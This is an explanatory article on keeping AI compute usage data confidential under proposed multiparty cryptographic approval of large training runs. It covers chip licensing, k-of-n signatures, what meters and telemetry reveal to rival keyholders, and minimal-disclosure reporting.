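# Keeping AI compute usage data confidential from the parties who authorize large training runs

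## The meter, the threshold and the keyholders

Multiparty approval of AI training is a proposed form of regulation under which the largest training runs could go ahead only after several independent parties had approved them with cryptographic signatures. A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model, and for the most capable models it can occupy more than a hundred thousand specialised chips. The proposal is to count how much work these chips do and require approval for any run whose total will pass some limit. The counts are sensitive because they give clues to how much a company spends, when its next model will be ready and how it trains. In international versions of the proposal, some of the parties who approve a run are rivals of the company that wants to carry it out. The difficulty is to give the approving parties enough information to make a decision while revealing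 little else to them.

The *developer* is the organisation that trains the model. The *keyholders* are the parties whose signatures count toward approving a run, and the *threshold* is the amount of training compute above which a run needs their approval. A *meter* is hardware or software that records how much computing a chip or cluster has done. The *usage record* is everything the meter stores (counts, times, chip identities, physical readings).

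### Why anyone would want several signatures

If there is a single approver, whoever controls it controls the clusters. A company that polices itself can start any run it can pay for, and a government with sole licensing power can approve its own projects and hold up everyone else's. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) describes spreading control of the "start switch" over several parties, who would hold digital votes and vetoes on the use of large amounts of compute. The hope is that no single actor could then take a step that harms everyone. The paper's precedent is the permissive action link, a lock on nuclear weapons that opens only when more than one authorised person takes part.

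Suspicion between competitors is another argument for having rivals among the keyholders. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, explain that an organisation that suspects its competitors of breaking the rules fears falling behind if it follows them, so everyone races. Reliable evidence that the others comply would reduce some of that pressure, and rivals are the ones who need convincing.

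Sastry and colleagues call the idea speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme scenarios. They point out that a veto diffuses power in one sense but concentrates it in another, because every veto-holder can block a technical advance. Well-meant vetoes have in the past obstructed the goals they were supposed to serve.

### Thresholds in law

Lawmakers already use compute to decide which models deserve attention. They measure it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying 1.5 by 2.25. The EU's AI Act, as the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes it, defines the term as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". A run's size is the total number of FLOP it uses, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second.

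Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, consolidated to 27 July 2026, a general-purpose model whose total training compute is above the threshold of 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and is classed as a model with systemic risk. Its provider then has extra duties, such as assessing and mitigating those risks and reporting serious incidents. These rules have applied since August 2025 and enforcement began in August 2026, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The threshold is becoming outdated. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that observers expected tens of models to pass it within months and that the European Commission, which can change it, had not committed to doing so.

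The United States previously had a higher threshold. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report any system trained with more than 10^26 operations, as O'Gara and colleagues note. President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025).

Neither instrument required developers to ask permission to train, and both relied on figures that developers supplied themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms, found that no jurisdiction had an independent technical way to check whether reported compute was accurate or whether a developer had disclosed every relevant run. The law therefore provides a precedent for the threshold but not for the meter or the keyholders.

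### How a chip can enforce an allowance

The most fully developed way to link a count of compute use to a permission is offline licensing, in which a chip works only while it holds an unused licence from a regulator. It relies on two standard cryptographic tools.

A *hash* is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. The widely used function SHA-256 produces hashes of 64 characters. Its hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and its hash of "Hello", with a capital, begins 185f8db3. The same input always gives the same hash, any change gives a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share a hash.

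A *digital signature* shows who approved a message and that nobody has altered it since. The signer signs with a private key, which stays secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Suppose a regulator signs the message "chip 4711 may run for 1,000 cycles". If the chip's owner changes 1,000 to 10,000, the check fails, and the owner cannot make a valid signature for the new message without the regulator's private key. The signer usually signs the message's hash, which is shorter.

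Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, sets out a minimal design that a chip maker might deliver as a firmware update, firmware being the low-level software that runs a chip. It works like this:

1. The regulator issues a licence, a small file that contains the identity of one chip, a serial number for the licence and an allowance of computing work. The regulator signs it.
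2. When the chip starts up, it looks in protected memory for a licence. It checks that the chip identity matches, that the serial number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance is a sensible number and that the signature fits the regulator's public key.
3. If all of that holds, the chip records the serial number as used and adds the allowance to its meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence. If there is none, it returns an error message and does no further computing.

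The scheme is "offline" because the chip needs no network connection. Its owner can request licences by email or through a web portal and load them by hand. The regulator can stop a chip by not issuing new licences. Petrie (2025) explains in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that no "off" signal can reliably reach a chip in an unknown, shielded location, so the safe arrangement is for the chip to stop working unless it keeps receiving permission. Petrie's later design moves the check from firmware into the circuitry, with thousands of small blocks on each chip. Each block holds its own allowance and controls some logic the chip needs to work. Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5% of the area of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. These are engineering estimates for hardware that nobody has manufactured.

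Most of the rules in the licence exist to stop cheating. The serial number prevents an owner from using one licence twice, and the chip identity prevents an owner from copying it to other chips. It is harder to prevent stockpiling, where an owner saves up licences in case the regulator stops issuing them. Petrie suggests that the regulator demand evidence of use before granting more. This evidence would be an *attestation*, a statement signed by the chip about what it has run or measured. This would prevent stockpiling, but the regulator would then receive regular readings from every chip.

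What the meter should count is an open question. O'Gara and colleagues list several candidates, including arithmetic operations, energy, data moved to memory and traffic between chips. Petrie chose clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work, because every AI chip can already count them and they track how long the chip is in use. Clock cycles have a drawback for a FLOP threshold, because a chip ticks at the same rate whether it is computing at full capacity or mostly waiting for data.

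### Approval by k of n

More than one regulator can sign a licence. In a k-of-n scheme, any k of the n keyholders can approve it. The simplest implementation stores all n public keys on the chip, which accepts a licence only if it carries at least k valid signatures from different keys. Blocking a run therefore takes n − k + 1 refusals.

The proposals differ in their choice of k. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, has chips start a large run only once all parties have cryptographically approved it, and Sastry and colleagues likewise describe chips that need every party's signature. In both, k equals n, so one refusal or one lost key is enough to block a run. Petrie mentions requiring signatures from two thirds of the approved regulators to protect against key theft. A thief could defeat a single-signature system with one regulator's private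 key, but would have to steal keys from several institutions to defeat this one. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Interim Report*, instead apply a k-of-n quorum to firmware updates that would change the rules inside a tamper-proof design they call flexHEG.

As of December 2026, no such regime or pilot is known to be operating. In April Ansari put multiparty control of training runs in the lowest of four feasibility classes, "speculative", and wrote "No prototype exists". Ansari's unsolved questions include who picks the keyholders, how they manage their keys and what happens when one of them fails to answer. Some of the parts do exist. Intel sells a product that unlocks chip features by licence, and the H100 checks its firmware's signature at start-up. But current American policy is at odds with such a regime. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement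 last month* (2026) reports that the June order explicitly prohibits licensing or preclearance requirements and only encourages developers to give the government 30 days of access before a public release.

### An example regime

There is no real case to calculate with, so this example uses round numbers for an invented company.

A developer owns 100,000 chips. Each has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and achieves 40% of it on average, a share known as utilisation. The threshold is 10^26 FLOP. The cluster therefore performs

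100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second,

and reaches the threshold after 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. By then each chip has done 10^21 FLOP. The EU's lower figure of 10^25 would go by in under three days.

A run above the threshold needs signatures from three of five keyholders: the home government, a foreign government, two rival developers and an independent body.

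Petrie's sample licence allows one chip 10^15 clock cycles. At two billion cycles a second, that lasts 500,000 seconds, or just under six days, so each chip needs five licences to reach the threshold and the cluster needs half a million. The clock-cycle problem also arises here, because a regulator who does not know the utilisation and cautiously counts every cycle at peak speed would conclude that the cluster had reached 10^26 FLOP after 11.6 days, when the correct figure is 29. To get that figure right, the regulator has to learn the utilisation, which a rival would also very much like to know.

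The arithmetic also assumes that all 100,000 chips work on one run the whole time, but real clusters do many jobs at once. The threshold applies to the compute used to train a model, while a meter counts everything a chip has done, so somebody has to record which work belonged to which project. That record reveals much more than a total would.

### The conflict

Of the five keyholders, only the independent body and perhaps the home government have no obvious use for the developer's secrets. Approval takes three signatures, so at least one must come from the other three keyholders, each of which competes with the developer or with the developer's country. Those three can also approve or block any run by voting together. A higher k would only require more of them to consent.

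Sastry and colleagues describe the problem in general terms. Vote-holders need to know the relevant features of a run to make an informed decision, but some of those features are sensitive, so the information they receive has to be "very carefully scoped". Developers increasingly withhold how much compute they used for their flagship models, because the figure helps a competitor or a hostile state judge how much it would have to invest to match them. Even within the company, only a select group of employees has access to some of the details that regulators want.

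Ordinary licensing would reveal much of this information before anyone had asked about safety. In Petrie's scheme, the owner submits a list of chip identities, which shows how many chips there are, and requests new licences at a rate that shows how heavily the chips are used. The owner might also have to state the location and purpose. One regulator bound by domestic secrecy law might be an acceptable recipient, but five keyholders, two of them competitors, would be harder to accept. They could infer much more from the data than the totals.

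Telling the keyholders nothing also fails, because a developer that wants to avoid the vote has an incentive to understate its usage, and a keyholder who takes the developer's word adds no check by signing. The keyholders need evidence the developer could not have faked, and it should reveal as little as possible beyond the point they have to decide.

One starting point is a cryptographic *commitment*, which hides a number while preventing its owner from changing it later. Say the developer has used 73% of the threshold. It writes down 73, adds a long random string, hashes the two together and gives the hash to all five keyholders. They cannot work back from the hash to the number. Without the random string, a rival could hash every whole number from 0 to 100 and see which one matches. If a dispute arises, the developer reveals the 73 and the string, and anyone can recompute the hash and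 check that it matches. The developer cannot claim to have written 41, because it would need a second string that produces the same hash when combined with 41.

A commitment prevents a number from being changed undetected, but it doesn't show that the number was correct to begin with. If the developer entered 73 when the true figure was 130, the hash would look just as valid, so the meter has to sign the sealed value.

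## What a usage record tells a rival

A signature from the meter shows that a number is genuine, but the meter has to store a good deal of other data to produce that number. Anyone who can read the stored data can work out things the developer never meant to disclose. These fall under three headings:

- *Scale*: how much computing the developer has and uses, which also indicates what it spends.
- *Schedule*: when its runs start and finish, and so when its next model is likely to appear.
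- *Methods*: the technical choices behind a model, such as its size and structure, the amount of data and the way the developer trains it.

Some fields of a usage record give away much more than others.

| Field | Scale | Schedule | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total FLOP of a finished run | Size of the run | Little | A rough guess at model size and data |
| Daily FLOP totals | Approximate number of chips | Start, end and interruptions | Little |
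| Chip identities | Exact number and type of chips | Dates when the cluster grows | Little |
| Utilisation | Chip count, if combined with a FLOP total | Little | How efficiently the developer runs its chips |
| Power, temperature, memory and traffic readings | Customer demand | Start, end and interruptions | Type of work, and possibly the model's structure |

### Counting the chips

Suppose that a rival keyholder in the example regime sees one figure, the cluster's total for a single day. It is about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Dividing by the 86,400 seconds in a day gives 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second. The chip maker publishes the peak speed of its chips, here 10^15 FLOP per second. If the rival assumes that the developer achieves 40% of the peak, each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, and

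4 × 10^19 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 100,000 chips.

The weak point of this estimate is the assumed 40% utilisation. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) gives a range of 40% to 70% for training the most advanced models. At 70%, just under 60,000 chips would produce the same total. The rival can therefore estimate that the cluster has between 60,000 and 100,000 chips, which is good enough for budgeting. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, matching it would cost between $1.7 billion and $3 billion.

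With a list of chip identities, or a FLOP log for each chip, a rival could run the calculation in reverse and find the utilisation without guessing. If the utilisation were 40%, a rival that gets 30% out of the same chips would learn that it needs a third more of them to keep up, and that someone has found a better way to organise the work.

Meters on chips that serve customers would reveal a developer's customer demand. Developers use similar chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), for training and for *inference*, which means running a finished model to answer requests. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) reports measurements in which GPU power during inference closely followed the number of active requests until the chip neared its limit. A competitor with such readings could see demand rise and fall by the hour and tell whether it was growing from month to month. Approving training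 runs doesn't require this information, but a meter that covers every chip would collect it.

### Reading the calendar

A rival who regularly sees a training run's cumulative compute can work out its timetable. Suppose the total is 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP after day 5 and 3.5 × 10^25 after day 10. The cluster has averaged 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day, and at that rate it will reach the 10^26 threshold on day 29. The rival can predict this almost three weeks ahead.

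When the daily figure later drops, the run has probably finished. If it drops and then recovers, something probably went wrong. Developers usually refine and test a model for some time between the end of the run and its release, and a rival that has seen how long this takes once or twice can estimate the next launch date. It could then bring forward its own release or cut its prices the week before. Even the dates of a developer's approval requests reveal some of this information.

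Physical readings make the start of a training run easy to detect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that many chips may sit idle beforehand and then begin processing together, so energy use, network traffic and memory use all jump at once. It cites power swings of tens of megawatts across the data centre where Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B. Training a frontier model typically takes several months, according to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, so a rival that detects the start would usually know about the run long before it ends.

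### Guessing the model from the total

A finished total also gives some information about methods, through a standard approximation:

C = 6ND.

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of *parameters* (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) and D is the number of *tokens* (the word fragments it trains on). The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes 2 FLOP, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much, or another 4.

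With C = 10^26, the product of N and D has to be about 1.7 × 10^25. That is one equation with two unknowns, so the rival needs another assumption. The usual one is a rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter. It dates from 2022, when Hoffmann and colleagues published the scaling study known by the name of its model, Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the study fitted its formula to more than 400 models. If D = 20N, then

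C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N²,

N = √(10^26 ÷ 120) ≈ 0.9 trillion parameters,

D = 20N ≈ 18 trillion tokens.

The answer looks precise but is probably wrong for a model trained in 2026, for several reasons.

**Longer training.** The rule gives the best result for a fixed training budget, and ignores what the model costs to run afterwards. A company that expects millions of users saves money by training a smaller model for longer, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, as *Agentic Large Language Models* points out. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) gives other examples, including Llama 2 7B with 2 trillion tokens and Google's Gemma 7B with 6 trillion, which work out at about 290 and 860 tokens per parameter. (The paper labels these figures as multiples of the recommended ratio, but they are the ratios themselves.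 Llama 2 7B exceeded the rule about 14 times over.)

Even the best ratio of training tokens to parameters for a fixed compute budget is unsettled. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found a best ratio of 10 to 12 tokens per parameter on the datasets it tested, with no clear change as compute increased.

**Sparse models.** Many recent models have a *mixture-of-experts* design, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. For these models, N in the formula counts only the active parameters, so the total compute does not directly indicate how many parameters the model has altogether. A model with 240 billion active parameters that uses a twentieth of its parameters for each token has 4.8 trillion in total. Sparse models also depart from the 20-token rule. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) found that developers had trained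 open frontier models of this type released since 2025 on several hundred tokens per active parameter. The paper attributes this partly to the design, which favours more data, and partly to the wish to save on running costs.

**Reinforcement learning.** After the main training on text, developers have a model attempt tasks, score the attempts and adjust the model towards the better ones. Producing an attempt takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, because the model is only making predictions, and the developer may discard many attempts. The factor of 6 therefore doesn't fit this work, and its tokens are not part of the original dataset. If 40% of the 10^26 FLOP went into reinforcement learning, applying the 20-token rule to the remaining 60% would give 0.7 trillion parameters and 14 trillion tokens, but a rival who knows only the total can't tell whether the share was 40% or 4%.

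The table applies the formula to the same total with different ratios, ignoring reinforcement learning.

| Tokens per (active) parameter | Basis for the ratio | Parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | The 2025 estimate of the optimum | 1.2 trillion | 14 trillion |
| 20 | The 2022 rule | 0.9 trillion | 18 trillion |
| 300 | Round number for recent sparse models | 0.24 trillion | 71 trillion |
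| 1,900 | Llama 3 8B | 0.09 trillion | 178 trillion |

The estimates of model size differ by a factor of 13, so a rival can learn little about methods from the compute total alone. The total is more useful to a rival that has another clue. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, notes that outsiders may be able to infer part of a model's architecture from its outputs and response times. If a rival inferred 200 billion active parameters this way, it could use the total to calculate the amount of training data, about 83 trillion tokens. A developer would like to know how much data a competitor has collected.

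### What physical readings reveal

Chips also produce readings of their own condition, called *telemetry*. A regulator has good reason to want them, because a FLOP count doesn't show whether a chip was training a model or doing something else. Several teams have measured how much these readings reveal.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether a regulator could recognise training from nine counters read once a second. The counters cover how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds and the data going in and out. They made 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a data-centre chip. The runs included training, inference and unrelated work such as scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. A classifier, a program that learns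 categories from labelled examples, separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy on runs it had not learned from. It did almost as well with five seconds of readings as with thirty.

The physical explanation is that training on a token takes about three times as much computation as just processing it, which is also where the 6 in 6ND comes from. Rahman and Tajdari argue that the extra energy this takes is very hard to avoid.

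Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used a *side channel*, a physical or timing signal that reveals something about a computation. Working from outside the chip, they recorded the current that a single Nvidia H200 drew, in 930 five-second traces covering 17 public language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier sorted the traces into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen before. Training stood out mainly because of the moment in each step when the parameters change. The 97% is for a three-way choice and the 98.2% for a two-way choice, so the figures do not show which method is better. Gargiulo and Kulp's method does not need the chip's own counters, but the observer must get physically close to the chip. Both teams also disguised training as other work. Detection generally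 held up well once the classifier had learned from similar disguises, but it was weaker against some new ones.

These results would be useful to a regulator but less so to a rival. From the label "training", a rival could learn only how the developer divides its chips between new models and existing customers, and part of its schedule. To learn about methods, the rival would need readings that vary with the developer's technical choices.

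Power use varies with the settings of a training run. In *LLM-PowerTrace*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) systematically changed the settings across 1,788 runs of *fine-tuning*, the further training of an existing model, and compared power traces recorded ten times a second. The main runs used four GPUs each. Each training step has a short burst of high power while the model makes its predictions, then a longer, more variable stretch while the chips calculate the adjustments. Power falls to a plateau whenever the system saves a copy of the model, so the trace shows how often it saves. The trace also has a repeating pattern that depends on how many small batches make up each step. Larger models, larger batches and longer texts generally raise power, but only up to a limit that depends on the hardware. Beyond that limit, extra work mostly makes the run longer, and different settings start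 to produce similar traces.

Wang and colleagues collected the traces to help plan power grids, and they knew the settings beforehand. A rival would have to infer the settings from the traces, which is harder because several combinations of settings could produce similar traces.

### Recovering a model's structure

In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) worked backwards from a GPU's power and temperature to the model running inference on it. In their scenario, two customers share a cloud GPU, and one takes these readings without special privileges. The researchers took seven readings a second for two minutes on an Nvidia A40, a data-centre chip, and trained a classifier on them.

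The classifier named the right family for eight public language models from four families 89% of the time on average and 95% at best. Four of the models were T5, so always answering "T5" would have been right 50% of the time. Average accuracy on eight public image models was 84.75%. Accuracy on language models stayed near 89% when another job ran on the same chip.

The classifier also recovered some details of the models' structure. These models process text or images in a series of layers, each containing several attention heads that work in parallel to relate parts of the input to each other. Chaudhuri and colleagues could tell models apart by their number of layers or attention heads with 100% accuracy within the families they examined more closely. On nine models they had built themselves, accuracy was 100% for heads and at least 96% for layers.

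The 100% figures come from a classifier choosing between a few models it had been trained on, and in one family there were only two. It did not measure the number of layers in an unfamiliar model, and a competitor's unreleased model would match none of its examples. The largest language models tested had about 3 billion parameters and were running inference, whereas a frontier training run spreads a far larger model over tens of thousands of chips. Nobody has shown that power and temperature readings reveal a model's structure during such a run. However, a rival developer is better equipped to try than a university team, because it has its own large models and clusters for comparison.

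Chaudhuri and colleagues reported the problem to Nvidia before they published. By their account, the company replied that customers should disable telemetry for more security-sensitive uses, such as confidential computing (which hides a program's data from the machine's operator) and GPUs divided between several users. Nvidia also said it was cautiously evaluating how much more telemetry it could safely expose. Frontier training runs are among the most security-sensitive uses of commercial computing, and if developers disable telemetry for them, a meter that depends on it will have nothing to record.

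### Whether the counters preserve privacy

Rahman and Tajdari describe their nine counters as "privacy-preserving" and "content-agnostic" because the classifier has no access to code, model weights (the learned parameter values), training data or training settings. This accurately describes what the counters contain, since a temperature reading, for example, includes no source code.

Someone may still be able to infer a secret from the readings. Power and temperature, the two signals in the Energon experiment, are both among the nine counters. Chaudhuri and colleagues took readings seven times as often, so their results don't carry over directly to a meter that samples once a second, but such a meter would also record seven other signals. Rahman and Tajdari's own results hint at the problem. They report that their classifier learned to recognise the traffic between chips that is typical of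 one way of dividing a model among them. How a developer divides a model is a training method, and the classifier detected it without access to a settings file.

Usage data may also expose personal information about the developer's users. In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied models that compress a conversation into a fixed-size memory. Using an ordinary account on a partitioned A100 GPU, with no access to the private conversations, they inferred users' ages from the power draw of the whole chip. The users were synthetic and the conditions were controlled, with repeated requests, a known model and power readings many times a second.

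The evidence that a usage record can reveal training data is weaker. *TranScope* (2026) used low-level processor counters to test whether a text had been in a model's training set, and in most cases reached over 90% accuracy. But the test was to distinguish film reviews from random sequences, which is much easier than distinguishing a review the model had trained on from a similar one it had not. The tests also used small models and counters more detailed than the nine.

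The word "privacy-preserving" describes the classifier's output better than its input. If only the result "this chip was training" is disclosed outside the site, a rival learns very little about methods. But if the meter stores its second-by-second readings and a keyholder can request them, the rival can run any classifier on them, including ones developed years later.

### What is already public

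Outsiders can estimate a developer's scale without seeing its usage records, which lends some support to the objection that keeping them secret is pointless. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, publishes estimates of the capacity of large AI data centres, and publicly traded companies have to report large spending commitments to investors. A rival can therefore know roughly how much computing such a company is buying without being a keyholder.

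On scale, a meter would mainly make the public estimates more precise, and that matters less than developers might claim. But the public figures describe capacity and money, and don't show what the chips are doing. An outsider who knew that the developer in the example regime had 100,000 chips could work out that it was able to pass the threshold in 29 days, but not whether the chips were busy with one large run, ten small experiments or customer requests. Spending commitments are even less specific, since they cover future years and many sites. A usage record would show how computing was divided between projects and on what dates, and a signed reading would be more reliable than an estimate. Sastry and colleagues describe growing secrecy over compute figures, which suggests that developers believe the public estimates still leave something worth hiding.

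Methods are the least public of the three secrets and probably the most valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call them "algorithmic insights", meaning techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems. They cite an estimate that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the compute language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. A rival that obtains these insights can get the same result with fewer chips and reuse the insights in every later model.

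The RAND report also explains why a narrow leak can be enough. A large model's weights are so bulky that stealing them through a side channel would be impractical, but an insight may fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation, which even a slow or faint channel can carry. The report therefore includes side-channel attacks among the 44 routes by which an adversary might acquire insights. At the fourth of its five security levels, a developer would shield sensitive systems and generate noise to mask their emissions. A meter that keeps detailed physical readings would work against these precautions, because it would deliberately collect and store side-channel data.

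Any meter could add only so much to what a rival can already learn. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that some training techniques leave no obvious outward sign, and a better way of choosing training documents might look the same in a power trace as a worse one. The experts they consulted worried most about people, including employees who say too much at conferences or over dinner, so telemetry would add to leaks that a developer already has.

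Who receives the readings matters as much as what is in them. According to the report, a stolen training recipe is of little use to someone without the chips, data and engineers to act on it, though they could still sell it to someone who has them. The two rival developers among the five keyholders have all three. The foreign government is a separate problem, because at the report's highest security level a developer would limit its most sensitive insights to people cleared by a single country, with "no routine sharing with foreign governments". Such a developer could not share detailed readings that might expose its methods, whatever the keyholders had agreed.

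## Reporting only what the decision needs

If a developer hands its usage record to two rivals and a foreign government, they can work out its scale, its schedule and perhaps some of its methods. Sharing the record could also defeat the purpose of the regime. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a developer may speed up its work if it learns of a competitor's breakthrough, or hurry to stay ahead if it merely fears a leak. The keyholders therefore need to check whether a developer has followed the rules without receiving its record.

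### What minimal disclosure means

Once the developer and the keyholders have agreed on one question about the usage record R, that question can be written as a function f that turns any record into an answer, such as "yes" or "7.3 × 10^25". Disclosure is *minimal* when the keyholders learn nothing about R except f(R) and what follows from it.

The definition comes from secure multiparty computation, a branch of cryptography in which several parties calculate a joint result from data that each keeps secret. *Secure Multiparty Computation for Privacy-Preserving Data Mining* (Lindell and Pinkas, 2009) explains the standard test, which compares a real procedure with an imaginary one where an incorruptible outsider receives everyone's data, calculates the result and passes on only that. The real procedure is secure if a cheat can do no more damage in it than in the imaginary one. A metering procedure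 could pass this test and still accept a false record from a developer, because even the incorruptible outsider has to work with the data it receives. The meter's signature on the record has to prevent this.

The phrase "whatever follows from that value" permits more disclosure than it seems to. In one of Lindell and Pinkas's examples, two parties hold equally many numbers and compute the median of all of them. If the median is lower than every number the first party holds, that party learns that all of the second party's numbers are lower than its own. The definition permits this because announcing the median unavoidably reveals it. Keyholders can also use outside knowledge to infer more. If a rival knows from public estimates that a developer has 100,000 chips, and then learns that a run stayed under the threshold, it can conclude that the run took less than 29 days of the whole cluster's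 time.

Lindell and Pinkas treat choosing a safe function and computing it securely as separate problems, and their methods solve only the second. If the function's output reveals the developer's secrets, computing it securely does not protect them.

Some familiar safeguards still disclose more than the decision needs. Removing the developer's name from a full log does little to hide its identity, because only a handful of companies train at this scale and a log showing 100,000 chips at work would point to one of them. Encrypting the log protects it from outsiders, but a keyholder with the decryption key can read all of it. O'Gara and colleagues describe the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s with a built-in way for government agencies to access voice messages once they had established their authority. Worries about privacy and about flaws in the technology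 kept it from being widely adopted. Sending the log a year late would make the schedule in it out of date, but a good training method may still be worth copying.

### Four reports on the same run

Suppose the developer's run in the example regime has used 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or 73% of the threshold. The developer could report this in four ways.

| Report | What the keyholders receive | Decision it supports | What a rival learns |
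|---|---|---|---|
| Full log | Every count, time, chip identity and physical reading | Whether the developer misreported a run or split it up | Scale, schedule and possibly methods |
| Total | 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP | What fee to charge, or how much room the run has left | The run's approximate cost and a rough guess at model size |
| Size band | Between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP | Which level of duties applies | The run's cost to within a factor of ten |
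| Yes or no | "Under the threshold" | Whether the run needs approval | An upper limit on the run's size |

The reports differ greatly in size. The yes-or-no answer is one bit. If the log kept the nine counters that Rahman and Tajdari read once a second, 100,000 chips would add about 78 billion readings a day.

The full log is the only one of the four that would let keyholders investigate for themselves. If they suspect that a developer has split one large run into several smaller ones, a total for each piece won't show whether it did, and they would want to see which chips worked on what and when. That is a reason to give somebody access to the log, though not necessarily a rival. A size band makes sense if the rules have several levels, for example a risk assessment above 10^25 FLOP and keyholder approval above 10^26. If approval is the only consequence, the band reveals more than the decision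 needs.

For runs below the threshold, one bit may therefore be enough, provided the developer can prove that the answer is true, for example with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Whether so little information can restrain a determined cheat is a separate question. Asking about all the developer's runs at once would also keep rivals from learning how many there were, because the developer could answer "every run this quarter stayed under the threshold" instead of reporting on each run separately.

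Even a one-bit report depends on a judgement about which computing work belonged to which run and whether it was training at all. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists both classifying and verifying computing work as unsolved problems. A one-bit report hides the uncertainty in that judgement, so the parties have to agree beforehand how to resolve doubtful cases.

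Runs above the threshold need a different kind of report, because the size of a run isn't enough for the keyholders to decide whether to allow it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that key stakeholders approve or deny further computing according to current risk levels, legal status or compliance with safety protocols. A keyholder would have to know what the developer intends to build, how it will protect the finished model from theft, how it will test the model for dangerous abilities and what it will do if the model fails a test.

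A usage record contains hardly any of this information. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what cloud companies could tell regulators about their customers. A cloud company could probably determine from billing information and basic technical data whether a customer was training a large model and how much compute the training used. It would need direct access to the customer's code and data to verify what sort of data went into the training or whether the customer had run a particular safety test. A keyholder who demanded the full log to judge a developer's safeguards would therefore receive many commercial secrets but very little of what the decision requires.

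Minimal disclosure can still apply to these runs if the agreed function takes in other evidence. The keyholders might learn only that a developer completed a specified list of tests and that no result exceeded a specified limit. This works for safeguards that the parties can define in advance, but it works badly for an unusual purpose or a new kind of risk, which someone has to read about and consider. O'Gara and colleagues recommend sharing such information with as few people as necessary, which suggests that a small group of examiners should review it.

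### How small answers add up

A yes-or-no answer is safe only if the keyholders can't keep asking with different thresholds. Suppose they know that a run's total lies somewhere between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP and may choose a new threshold each time. They can play the game of guessing a number by halving the range. Because the range covers a factor of 100, the efficient choice is to halve it on a logarithmic scale, so the first question is whether the total is under 10^26. For the run of 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP, the questions go like this, with all figures in units of 10^25 FLOP:

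| Question | Answer | Range that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10? | Yes | 1 to 10 |
| Under 3.16? | No | 3.16 to 10 |
| Under 5.62? | No | 5.62 to 10 |
| Under 7.50? | Yes | 5.62 to 7.50 |
| Under 6.49? | No | 6.49 to 7.50 |
| Under 6.98? | No | 6.98 to 7.50 |
| Under 7.23? | No | 7.23 to 7.50 |

After seven answers, the top of the range is less than 4% above the bottom. In general, n answers leave a range whose top is 10^(2/2^n) times its bottom, so ten answers would narrow the total to within half a percent. Five keyholders with two questions each could get those ten answers by taking turns and sharing what they learn. The limit therefore has to apply to all the keyholders together rather than to each one separately.

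Most of the harm to confidentiality comes from choosing each question based on earlier answers. If the agreement had fixed seven thresholds beforehand, evenly spaced on a log scale, the answers would only have placed the total in one of eight bands, with the top of each band about 1.8 times the bottom.

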